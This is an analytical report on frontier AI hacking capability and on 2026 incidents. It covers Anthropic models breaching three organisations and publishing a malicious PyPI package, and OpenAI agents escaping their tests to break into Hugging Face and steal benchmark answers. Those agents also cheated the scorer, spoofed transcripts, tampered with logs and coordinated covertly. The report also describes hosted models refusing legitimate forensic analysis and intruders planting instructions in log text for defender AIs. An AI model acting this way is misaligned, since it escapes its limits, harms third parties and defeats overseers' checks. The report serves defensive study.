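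Both published exploits needed a network-administration permission that most hardened machines don't grant, so a single setting would have stopped them even though they got through the kernel's more elaborate defences. Anthropic says it has several exploits of similar complexity that don't need special permissions, which this setting wouldn't stop.

The Linux kernel's defences held up much better against remote attacks than against local ones. Mythos found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any of them into a working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. When Mythos was running on the machine as an ordinary user, it combined two, three or four flaws to take full control in nearly a dozen cases. A program on the machine can interact with the kernel in many more ways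 than a stranger on the internet can, which probably explains much of the difference. The remote result is from April, however, and may not hold for GPT-6 Astra.

### What repeated attempts do to a series of barriers

Suppose the manufacturer has four barriers between its office network and its customer records, and an AI intruder has a 50% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing all four in one attempt is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If the intruder makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9375^50, or about 4%, so it has about a 96% chance of reaching the records. If the manufacturer permanently removes the intruder after three attempts, that chance falls to about 18%.

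| Barriers | Chance of passing each | One attempt | Three attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 50% | 6.25% | 18% | 96% |
| Eight | 50% | 0.4% | 1% | 18% |
| Four | 80% | 41% | 79% | Almost 100% |
| Four, plus one impassable barrier | 50% for the four | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, removing the intruder after three attempts helps about as much as doubling the number of barriers. It helps much less if the intruder has a better model. If the intruder has an 80% chance of passing each barrier, three attempts are usually enough to get through them all, so the manufacturer would have to act during the first attempt.

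Fifty attempts also don't cost much. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened network cost $168, so fifty runs at that price would cost $8,400.

If an impassable barrier covers every route to the records, the intruder has no chance of reaching them, however often it tries. But the manufacturer can't be certain that the barrier covers every route. If there is a 5% chance that the barrier was misconfigured and left open, and the intruder would have a 96% chance of success over 50 attempts with it open, its overall chance is 5% of 96%, or just under 5%. More attempts could hardly raise this figure, because they can't open a closed barrier. Spending money on checking the configuration is therefore likely to do more good than spending it on a ninth or tenth laborious barrier.

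Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails when it doesn't understand something will probably fail again for the same reason, as Opus 4.6 did eight times in a row on Semgrep's OpenBSD file. In that case the 96% estimate is much too high. But it could also be too low, because an intruder that keeps its position after passing a barrier doesn't have to start again after each failure. It would need only eight tries on average to get past all four barriers.

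### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has tested models on two simulated networks since early 2026. The larger one, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as a 32-step attack, grouped into nine milestones, with the goal of stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. A model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. It gets a standard set of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

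The other network, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May). The first result for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

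| Model | Results published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in AISI's May post | Not completed |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

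If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement between the two versions of Mythos on The Last Ones might be partly luck. The improvement on Cooling Tower doesn't show that models had learned to attack industrial equipment, because in April Mythos got stuck in the office-computing part of that network. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on exact counts.

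The test networks were much easier targets than a well-run company's network. AISI says they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models weren't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The models also started inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In July, AISI said its test networks still lacked these defences.

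In terms of the worked example, these models were closer to having fifty attempts than three, because nobody was going to remove them from the network. The networks also couldn't test an impassable barrier, because AISI describes them as machines, services and vulnerabilities arranged into a chain of attack, so a way through always existed. The results show how well models overcome a series of laborious or difficult steps, but a company could still have a barrier that no such series gets past.

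GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network, which was a better test because its machines had automated protection. This is probably the best evidence that barriers alone won't hold against the newest models on a typical company network.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run on that network. If getting past each barrier had taken only luck and persistence, Sol should have succeeded occasionally, which suggests that the barriers required skill that Sol lacked and the newer models had. A company that had tested a similar network with Sol in the summer could easily have concluded that its barriers were impassable. To find out which barriers merely require more skill, defenders need to test them with the most capable model they can get. This is a good argument for defenders having AI as capable as their attackers' for testing, though a correct barrier doesn't need any AI once it's in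 place.

### Tests on real systems

Irregular's FrontierCyber comes closer to testing real barriers. Models attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a target may have no way in. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra in 86, which means about 62% held against Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in Irregular's highest category, Elite, and Irregular says that Astra wasn't able to successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

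This is encouraging for defenders, but an unsolved challenge may still be solvable. Astra later solved at least 52 of the 192 challenges that Sol left unsolved. Irregular's difficulty ratings are also predictions, and they aren't always accurate. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones. Irregular doesn't explain what makes a target fully hardened, so a company can't easily tell whether its systems would qualify.

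In one of Astra's successes, an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date phone could also change or delete them, which should have required another permission. The designers' rule was right, but the barrier failed because the phone didn't enforce that rule on every route to the messages.

Even organisations that specialise in security make such mistakes. In July AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used several frontier models to search a copy of its research platform for misconfigurations. They found one that would have let an attacker bypass access rules by impersonating other users. AISI fixed the problem, but an attacker with similar models and access might well have found it too.

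### Sandboxes and isolation software

A sandbox limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine. Browsers run code from web pages in a sandbox so that a malicious page can't read the user's files even if it exploits a flaw in the browser. To escape, an attacker usually needs at least one more flaw, in the sandbox or the operating system.

Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* claims that Mythos Preview is the first model to "consistently break through" the sandboxes in modern browsers and operating systems, and that other frontier models are stopped by them. The page promotes Anthropic's security work, and "consistently" is vague. In the April post, which gives the claim some support, Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos wrote one browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Mythos didn't work alone in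 another case, where Anthropic's staff worked with it to extend a browser exploit until a web page could take over the whole machine.

A sandbox's protection depends on how hard it is to find several flaws that fit together. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried in their internal tests by Mythos's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and assemble those components into a complete one.

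The most striking browser results come from tests without a sandbox. Mythos wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, while Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic ran this test on an imitation of the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the sandbox. Irregular also switched off the sandbox in its test of GPT-6 Astra, which exploited a flaw in a common browser. These results show that models have become much better at reaching the sandbox, and defenders should now assume that attackers will get that far.

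In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in expert-led assessments, had escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the machine when the browser opened a file. It had also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control. If the report is accurate, Anthropic's claim that other models stop at the sandbox is out of date. The report is also hard to reconcile with Irregular's statement about fully hardened targets, unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened" or the model succeeded only because of the experts' involvement. Outsiders can't settle this until the companies publish the details, which they shouldn't do before the browser makers have fixed the flaws.

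Hardware defences may not be enough either. In May, readers of Schneier on Security (2026) discussed an attack on Apple's macOS kernel that was reportedly developed with help from Mythos Preview and got past Memory Integrity Enforcement, a hardware defence that Apple had spent five years building. One reader argued that such mitigations slow attackers down but won't stop them. That is fair for defences designed to make memory flaws harder to exploit, but not for every barrier.

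Cloud providers use a program called a virtual machine monitor to divide one physical computer among several customers and keep them apart. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found a flaw in a monitor that is in production use and written in a memory-safe language. The flaw was in a section where the language's protections don't apply, and it let a customer's virtual machine write to the monitor's memory. Mythos could easily have used the flaw to crash the host computer, but it couldn't produce an exploit that took control.

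Both advocates and critics of memory-safe languages could cite this case, because the language didn't prevent the flaw but did confine mistakes of this kind to a small part of the code, where reviewers know to look. It is the only flaw in memory-safe isolation software that Carlini and colleagues describe, so it is weak evidence of how common such flaws are.

Mythos also found errors in widely used cryptography libraries, including a critical one that let an attacker bypass the check of a certificate, which proves a system's identity. In web applications, it found ways to log in without a password or a second factor. The mathematics behind the encryption was sound in these cases, but programmers had applied it incorrectly or had written login code that didn't do what they intended. In FreeBSD, the standard defences against one kind of memory flaw happened not to cover the code Mythos attacked.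 Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed that flaw as unexploitable if the model hadn't tried to exploit it.

In these failures, the models found rules that software didn't enforce everywhere, or code that enforced them badly. The failures don't show that a clever enough model can talk or reason its way past a correctly enforced rule. A small barrier, such as seL4's 10,000 lines of proven code, gives models few places to look for flaws. A browser's sandbox probably can't be nearly as small, because it has to let web pages play video, use the graphics chip and exchange data with the rest of the browser.

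### The FortiGate campaign

Most attackers in early 2026 were attempting easier attacks. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports that a Russian-speaking criminal got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February, with the help of several commercial AI services. These firewalls control traffic between a company's network and the internet, so the attacker was taking over the barriers themselves.

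AWS, Amazon's cloud business, saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. Their owners had left the management ports, where administrators log in, open to the internet with weak passwords and no second factor. A weak password is an almost purely laborious barrier. Closing the ports to outsiders would have made the passwords useless to the attacker without requiring any AI.

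Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reports that Amazon judged the attacker's technical abilities to be limited, and that AI helped them apply well-known techniques at every stage of the operation. The attacker got into about 15 firewalls a day but, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026), "showed limited ability to exploit hardened environments".

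This is evidence from the field that ordinary barriers can protect companies from a motivated attacker using AI. But the attacker was weak and used the commercial models of early 2026, before Mythos. Someone with GPT-6 Astra would presumably have done better against the hardened systems, though they would still have needed another way in wherever the management port was closed.

The campaign also shows that AI lets unskilled attackers look for missing barriers almost everywhere at once, though they may not get past better ones. Small companies were also protected by a barrier that relied on labor, because attacking them took more time than it was worth.

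### The three organisations that Anthropic's models entered

On 23 July, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cyber tests and stopped all cyber testing. By the next day, it had found that its models had broken into three organisations, which it notified on 27 July. The models could reach the internet because someone had misconfigured the tests. They ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, although Anthropic says they did have their usual safety training.

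*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the incidents went back to April. The barrier that failed was Anthropic's own test environment. It would have contained the models, however capable they were, if it had not been connected to the internet. Anthropic had some of the world's best AI for finding security mistakes, but that didn't help because nobody was using it to check this configuration.

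Anadolu Agency also reported that Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Such an attack doesn't have to break through a firewall, because the victim's own computer downloads and runs the package, usually with the permissions of whoever installed it. Organisations can limit the damage by allowing only approved packages and restricting what newly installed code can reach, but many developers would find this inconvenient.

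Other models have since used the same method in tests. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations, without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A company that closes its ports and protects its logins should therefore expect capable attackers to try to get in through the third-party software it installs.

Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions. So nobody at those two was going to remove the intruder, whether it made three attempts or fifty.

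## Whether detection and response can work with a weaker model

Removing an intruder early makes a series of barriers far more effective, but the defender has to notice the intruder first. A defender with a weaker model might miss the intruder if the attacker's model is good at imitating an employee.

### How defenders recognise an attack

Signature detection compares what is on a machine with a list of known attacks. Security companies collect malicious programs and record something distinctive about each one, such as a fingerprint calculated from the whole file or an unusual run of instructions. Antivirus software looks for those patterns. Checking for them is quick and takes little computing power, and a match usually means the program is malicious.

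But changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint, and programmers can write the same instructions in many ways. Malware authors have exploited this since the early 1990s with programs that scramble themselves each time they spread. A language model can rewrite the whole program, so that even the distinctive run of instructions disappears.

Behavioural detection looks at what a program or account does. A program that steals data can keep rewriting itself, but it still has to read stored passwords, log in with them, connect to other machines and send the data out. Elastic, which sells detection software, recommends watching for four actions: a service starting a command line or download tool that it doesn't normally use, a program collecting credentials, someone using those credentials in an unusual way, and a newly created program contacting an unfamiliar address. It advises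 companies to keep these checks on even for AI agents they have approved, because an intruder may be acting through one.

An intruder can escape behavioural detection too, by doing only what the owner of a stolen account would do. If the intruder uses a payroll clerk's login to open payroll files during office hours, the access records look normal. The defender then needs other information, such as whether the clerk is on holiday. A more capable model might check the holiday calendar without being told to, but a weaker one could do it if somebody had connected the calendar to the access records.

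### What PROMPTFLUX could do

Google's threat researchers described an early case of self-rewriting malware in their *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025. The program, PROMPTFLUX, sent Google's Gemini model requests for new code to help it evade antivirus software. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour.

PROMPTFLUX was still experimental. Google found that part of the program's self-updating code was switched off, and that it couldn't yet break into a network. Google also disabled the attacker's access to the service. The case shows that somebody was trying to defeat signatures this way, but not that it worked on real victims.

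Malware that rewrites itself through Gemini also gives defenders a new sign to look for, because it has to connect to Gemini, and an office computer with no AI software has little reason to do that. This connection is weaker evidence at companies where everyone uses AI. Elastic has a rule that records connections to common language models, but recommends using it to learn what is normal on a machine, not as evidence of an attack by itself. Malware that carried its own small model would avoid the connection but would use far more of the victim's memory and processing power.

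### What false alarms cost

Suppose the manufacturer's systems record a million events a day and its behavioural rules wrongly flag one in a thousand, producing about 1,000 false alarms. If an intruder sets off another 20 alerts, only about 2% of the day's alerts are real. Elastic says AI agents cut the time its security team needs to assess an alert from 30 minutes to under 3. At 30 minutes each, the manufacturer's 1,020 alerts would take 510 hours, a full day's work for 64 people. At 3 minutes each, they would take 51 hours, which six or seven people could manage in a day.

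A model that sorts security alerts can make many mistakes and still be useful. If a weaker model sorts 1,000 false alarms and 20 real alerts, and dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also a fifth of the real alerts, 50 false alarms and 16 real alerts remain. Almost a quarter of the remaining alerts are real, and those 16 probably involve the same few accounts and machines, so an analyst has a good chance of seeing the connection.

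This works only if the model's mistakes are scattered. An attacker who understood the model well enough might make all 20 alerts look like routine maintenance, and the model would dismiss every one. The case for equally capable AI in detection depends largely on how often attackers can do that.

Staff who have closed 500 harmless alerts in a week are also likely to close the next one quickly, even if it is real. In July 2026, security teams at two companies had alerts about the same group of AI agents, and neither team stopped the agents in time.

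### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload. On Saturday 11 July, OpenAI's agents uploaded a dataset whose settings pointed to files on the machine that would process it. The machine returned their contents, including credentials. The agents then used a second flaw, in how the system read dataset settings, to run their own commands on that machine.

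From there the agents collected more credentials, took control of the computer underneath, and spread through several clusters, which are groups of machines that share work. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

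The agents were supposed to be solving ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes they broke in to steal the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company examining what its agents had done. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than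 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 took part in the attack. When one agent found a working credential, others could use it.

### When each company noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and said in its first disclosure that linking several alerts had revealed the intrusion. Vectra AI, a security vendor, considers this the most useful lesson of the incident because each alert was noise by itself.

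Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), makes the detection look less successful. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals, but the system rated their severity too low, and nobody put them together during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the AI linked the alerts too late to prevent the damage.

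By 19:53 UTC on Saturday the agents controlled one of the underlying machines. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential that gave them administrator access to several clusters. They had that access for nearly 40 hours, until their last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday, which came after Hugging Face had cut off their network access. It isn't clear from these accounts how much of that time passed before the first alert. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

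OpenAI took longer, although the agents were running on its own computers. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using a software-storage service as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day the agents reached the internet again by another route.

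On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after another alert. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

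OpenAI owned the same models the attacker had, but the case shows that owning the best model is not enough when people see an alert and decide it can wait. OpenAI hadn't set its models to monitor these tests, so the case doesn't show that an equally capable monitor would have failed. In June, a much weaker model could have led to a better decision, as could a written rule to stop the test after any unexpected contact between test agents.

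### Controls that would have blocked each stage

The agents used some zero-days, mainly to get out of OpenAI's test environment. Inside Hugging Face, they relied much more on stolen credentials and settings that granted too much access. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the whole attack into seven steps and argues that none of them would have surprised a professional tester in 2015.

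The table lists the main weaknesses at Hugging Face and a control that would have closed each one. It is based on noze's summary of Hugging Face's own timeline and on OpenAI's report.

| Stage | What made it possible | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files on the first machine | The system checked remote addresses in a dataset's settings but not local file paths | Check local paths too |
| Running commands there | The system executed code hidden in the settings | Never treat a user's settings as code |
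| Controlling the underlying computer | Programs on it could get cloud credentials and start new programs with full access to the host | Block the credential service and refuse such programs |
| Administering several clusters | A setup error gave a shared account full administrator rights | Least privilege |
| Joining the internal network | A valid network key was stored where the agents could read it | Store keys elsewhere and approve new devices by hand |
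| Sending commands and data | The machines could reach public file-sharing sites | Allow only the connections that the job requires |

None of these controls needs AI, and some stopped the agents where the controls were in place. Elastic notes that Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses blocked an early attempt to reach the cloud credential service. OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face machine and stole its temporary credentials, but the cluster blocked the agent's attempt to read stored secrets. Agents using OpenAI's unreleased research model got much further, partly because they found other credentials with wider permissions.

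If one gap had been closed, the agents might simply have used another, as they did when the address list stopped them and they switched from remote addresses to local files. Controlling outgoing connections would also have missed some of their commands, which they passed through public datasets on Hugging Face itself that its machines presumably had to be able to read. Correcting the shared administrator account would more likely have limited the damage, because it would have removed a quick route from one cluster to several.

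This is good evidence for the engineering position, although Hugging Face is a technology company with a competent security team and still had all six weaknesses. Willison (2026) quotes its conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". AI agents can test far more paths than human attackers can, and replace a failed one much faster. The first capable agent that gets inside is now likely to find a setup error that might have gone unnoticed for years. OpenAI draws a similar lesson, and still recommends least privilege, separation and strong authentication, but wants several independent controls for each purpose and AI agents that keep testing the controls.

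### What GLM-5.2 did after the attack

Hugging Face had to interpret roughly 17,600 recorded actions to find out what the agents had done. Hosted models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, refused the work and treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, which was several months behind the best models in AISI's tests, so a weaker model was analysing the work of a stronger one.

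Much of the evidence was hard to read because the agents had compressed their data, split it into pieces and scrambled it with a key. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as a search that reversed the scrambling. GLM-5.2 helped work out the scheme, decode the data and build a tool for browsing the results.

However, a weaker model can analyze an attack afterward much more easily than it can stop one. The logs don't change while the model reads them, so it can try a decoding method, see whether readable text comes out, and try again. The agents had also been careless. Elastic reports that they left encryption keys behind, repeated commands that had already succeeded, and used search terms that revealed which test they were trying to solve. A criminal trying to stay hidden would probably leave less evidence.

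GLM-5.2's success supports the claims that defenders need capable AI because of the volume of evidence, and that a model some months old can handle that volume. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could have prevented the intrusion, because GLM-5.2 never faced the decision a defending model would have had to make during the attack: whether to cut off a working production system on a Saturday, based on a handful of alerts and without knowing what came next.

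Even the analysis had gaps that no model could have filled. Hugging Face worked from the logs it could recover, mostly from one outside machine the agents had used as a base. OpenAI had records from the attacking side and could describe agents working in separate tests, but attackers seldom publish reports that defenders can use.

### Whether humans are too slow

"Breakout time" is the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. CrowdStrike, which sells detection and response services, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025. The figure covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike saw, but it is a useful estimate of how long a defender has to stop an intrusion before it spreads.

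Suppose the manufacturer's software raises an alert after 5 minutes. The person on call then takes 15 minutes to reach a computer, 20 to understand the alert, and 10 to get permission to disconnect the machine. The response takes 50 minutes in total, and by then the average criminal is already on another machine. A more knowledgeable employee might save 10 minutes, which isn't enough.

AI agents can also be quick after that. Zero Hunt describes an attack that the security company Sysdig observed in May 2026. The attacker got in through a known flaw, and an AI agent appears to have done the rest. It stole cloud credentials, used them to get a key to an internal machine, and copied a company database. The whole attack took less than an hour.

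The Hugging Face intrusion was slower. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time from the first foothold to full control of an underlying machine at 4 hours and 53 minutes. CrowdStrike's measure is slightly different, but this is long enough for a person to wake up, read an alert and act. The agents needed almost three more hours to get administrator access to several clusters. A human team that responded promptly could have stopped them before then.

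The SC Media opinion column *Why human-speed defense has failed* puts more weight on persistence. Most of the agents' actions led nowhere, but they could keep trying for days, which no human could do. That persistence helps an attacker search for a way through, but the failed attempts also give a defender more to notice. The agents performed 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July alone, and an employee's account that made even 77 strange requests in a day ought to attract attention.

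A stealthier model could change this. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection. The newest models therefore seem to have improved more at breaking in than at staying hidden, although one company's tests are weak evidence for a general claim.

### Which responses need reasoning

Software that follows fixed rules can carry out some responses in seconds. If someone uses one of the manufacturer's planted credentials, it can lock the machine involved without first determining why. If a program that only processes datasets tries to start another program with full access to the host, it can block the attempt. Elastic already sells rules that raise an alert on this kind of event. The company can choose to connect such an alert to an automatic block without needing a better model.

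Other responses need judgement because a mistake is expensive. A simple calculation shows where. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, L the loss if the company does nothing, and C the cost of interrupting honest work. Acting is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which means when p is greater than C / (C + L). Suppose an undetected intruder would cost the manufacturer $1 million, and that acting now would prevent the loss.

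| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Act if the probability of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lock one employee's account | $50 | 0.005% |
| Disconnect a file server | $5,000 | 0.5% |
| Stop the production line | $100,000 | 9% |

A weak model may be unable to tell whether the probability is 3% or 15%. This doesn't matter for the employee's account and the file server, because both figures are far above the threshold. For the production line, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions, so a model with better judgement could save a lot of money or prevent a lot of damage. The calculation treats each alert separately, but a company whose rules lock 500 accounts a day would soon have to raise the threshold for locking one.

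Defenders can also reduce the need for judgement by making responses less disruptive. If the manufacturer can disconnect one part of the production line without stopping the rest, a false alarm does less harm, so the manufacturer can act with less certainty that an attack is real. The same is true if staff can restore a locked account in two minutes. For a company that can't afford the best model, making responses less disruptive may be a better investment than trying to get one.

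The remaining detection problem is an intruder whose every action looks routine. The argument that defenders need equally capable AI is most plausible here. The Hugging Face case is least informative on this problem because its agents were noisy.

### Comparing models as defenders

There are far fewer direct comparisons of weaker and stronger models on detection and response than on attack. In September 2025 Meta and CrowdStrike released CyberSOCEval, a test of how well models analyse malware and reports about attackers. Larger and newer models tended to do better, but reasoning at length helped models less than it does in mathematics and programming. This suggests that general ability helps with analysis, but that a model's score on other tasks isn't enough to tell how useful it would be to a defender. The models tested are now old, and the test has them answer questions about attacks rather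 than detect them.

After the July incident, OpenAI tested a defence it already offers to customers, in which one model reviews another's riskier actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI checked. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own product on an attack it already understood. Hugging Face also couldn't have used this method, because it had no access to the agents' actions before they reached its network.

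Elastic replayed the intrusion through its AI tool, using public information and invented data, to show how the tool joins separate alerts into one account of an attack. The demonstration can show that the alerts fit together, but not whether the tool would have picked them out from the unrelated alerts in a normal week at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's records could support a better experiment. Researchers could mix the alerts from 11 to 13 July with those from several uneventful weekends, feed them in order to models of different ages, and record when each model first raised the alarm about the attack and how many false alarms it had raised by then. If GLM-5.2 raised the alarm before 22:43 on the Saturday about as reliably as a frontier model, defenders would have good reason to save money by using the weaker model. If only the strongest models did so, the case for parity in detection would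 be much stronger. Because this attacker was noisy, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with one trying to stay hidden.

### When the attacker deceives the defender's AI

An intruder partly controls the text in the security logs that an AI reads. They can choose the names of files, accounts and programs, and can use one of those names to tell the AI to treat the activity as approved maintenance. Language models sometimes follow instructions they find in material they were only meant to analyse. An intruder could also stage a decoy attack elsewhere, or make legitimate activity look so suspicious that the AI shuts down the production line.

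The July incident gives some idea of how far capable agents will go to fool an automated judge. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days working together on how to make the scoring software accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with the logs. OpenAI's report adds that models tried to put malicious code into the scorer's environment and printed misleading output for the scorer to read.

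Noze reports that 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. These statements may refer to different records, since an agent can fake what appears in its own session without changing a copy stored elsewhere. Either way, a defender's AI should work from logs that the monitored machines can add to but not alter. This is an old precaution, but it matters more when those machines may be running an intruder's agent.

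The agents attacked the scorer without being told to, though the scorer was not a security monitor and OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. A defender who relies on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 gains privacy and freedom from refusals, but attackers can easily practise against a copy of the model.

A stronger model would probably be harder to fool, but that may not be enough when the attacker has an equally strong model and time to prepare. Defenders can limit the damage a successful deception can do. An AI that can lock accounts but not unlock them can't let an intruder back in, even if it is deceived by text in a file name. Fixed rules for the clearest signals should run separately, so that the AI can't dismiss an alert that someone has used a planted credential. For the most disruptive responses, defenders can require agreement from a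 second, different model or from a person.
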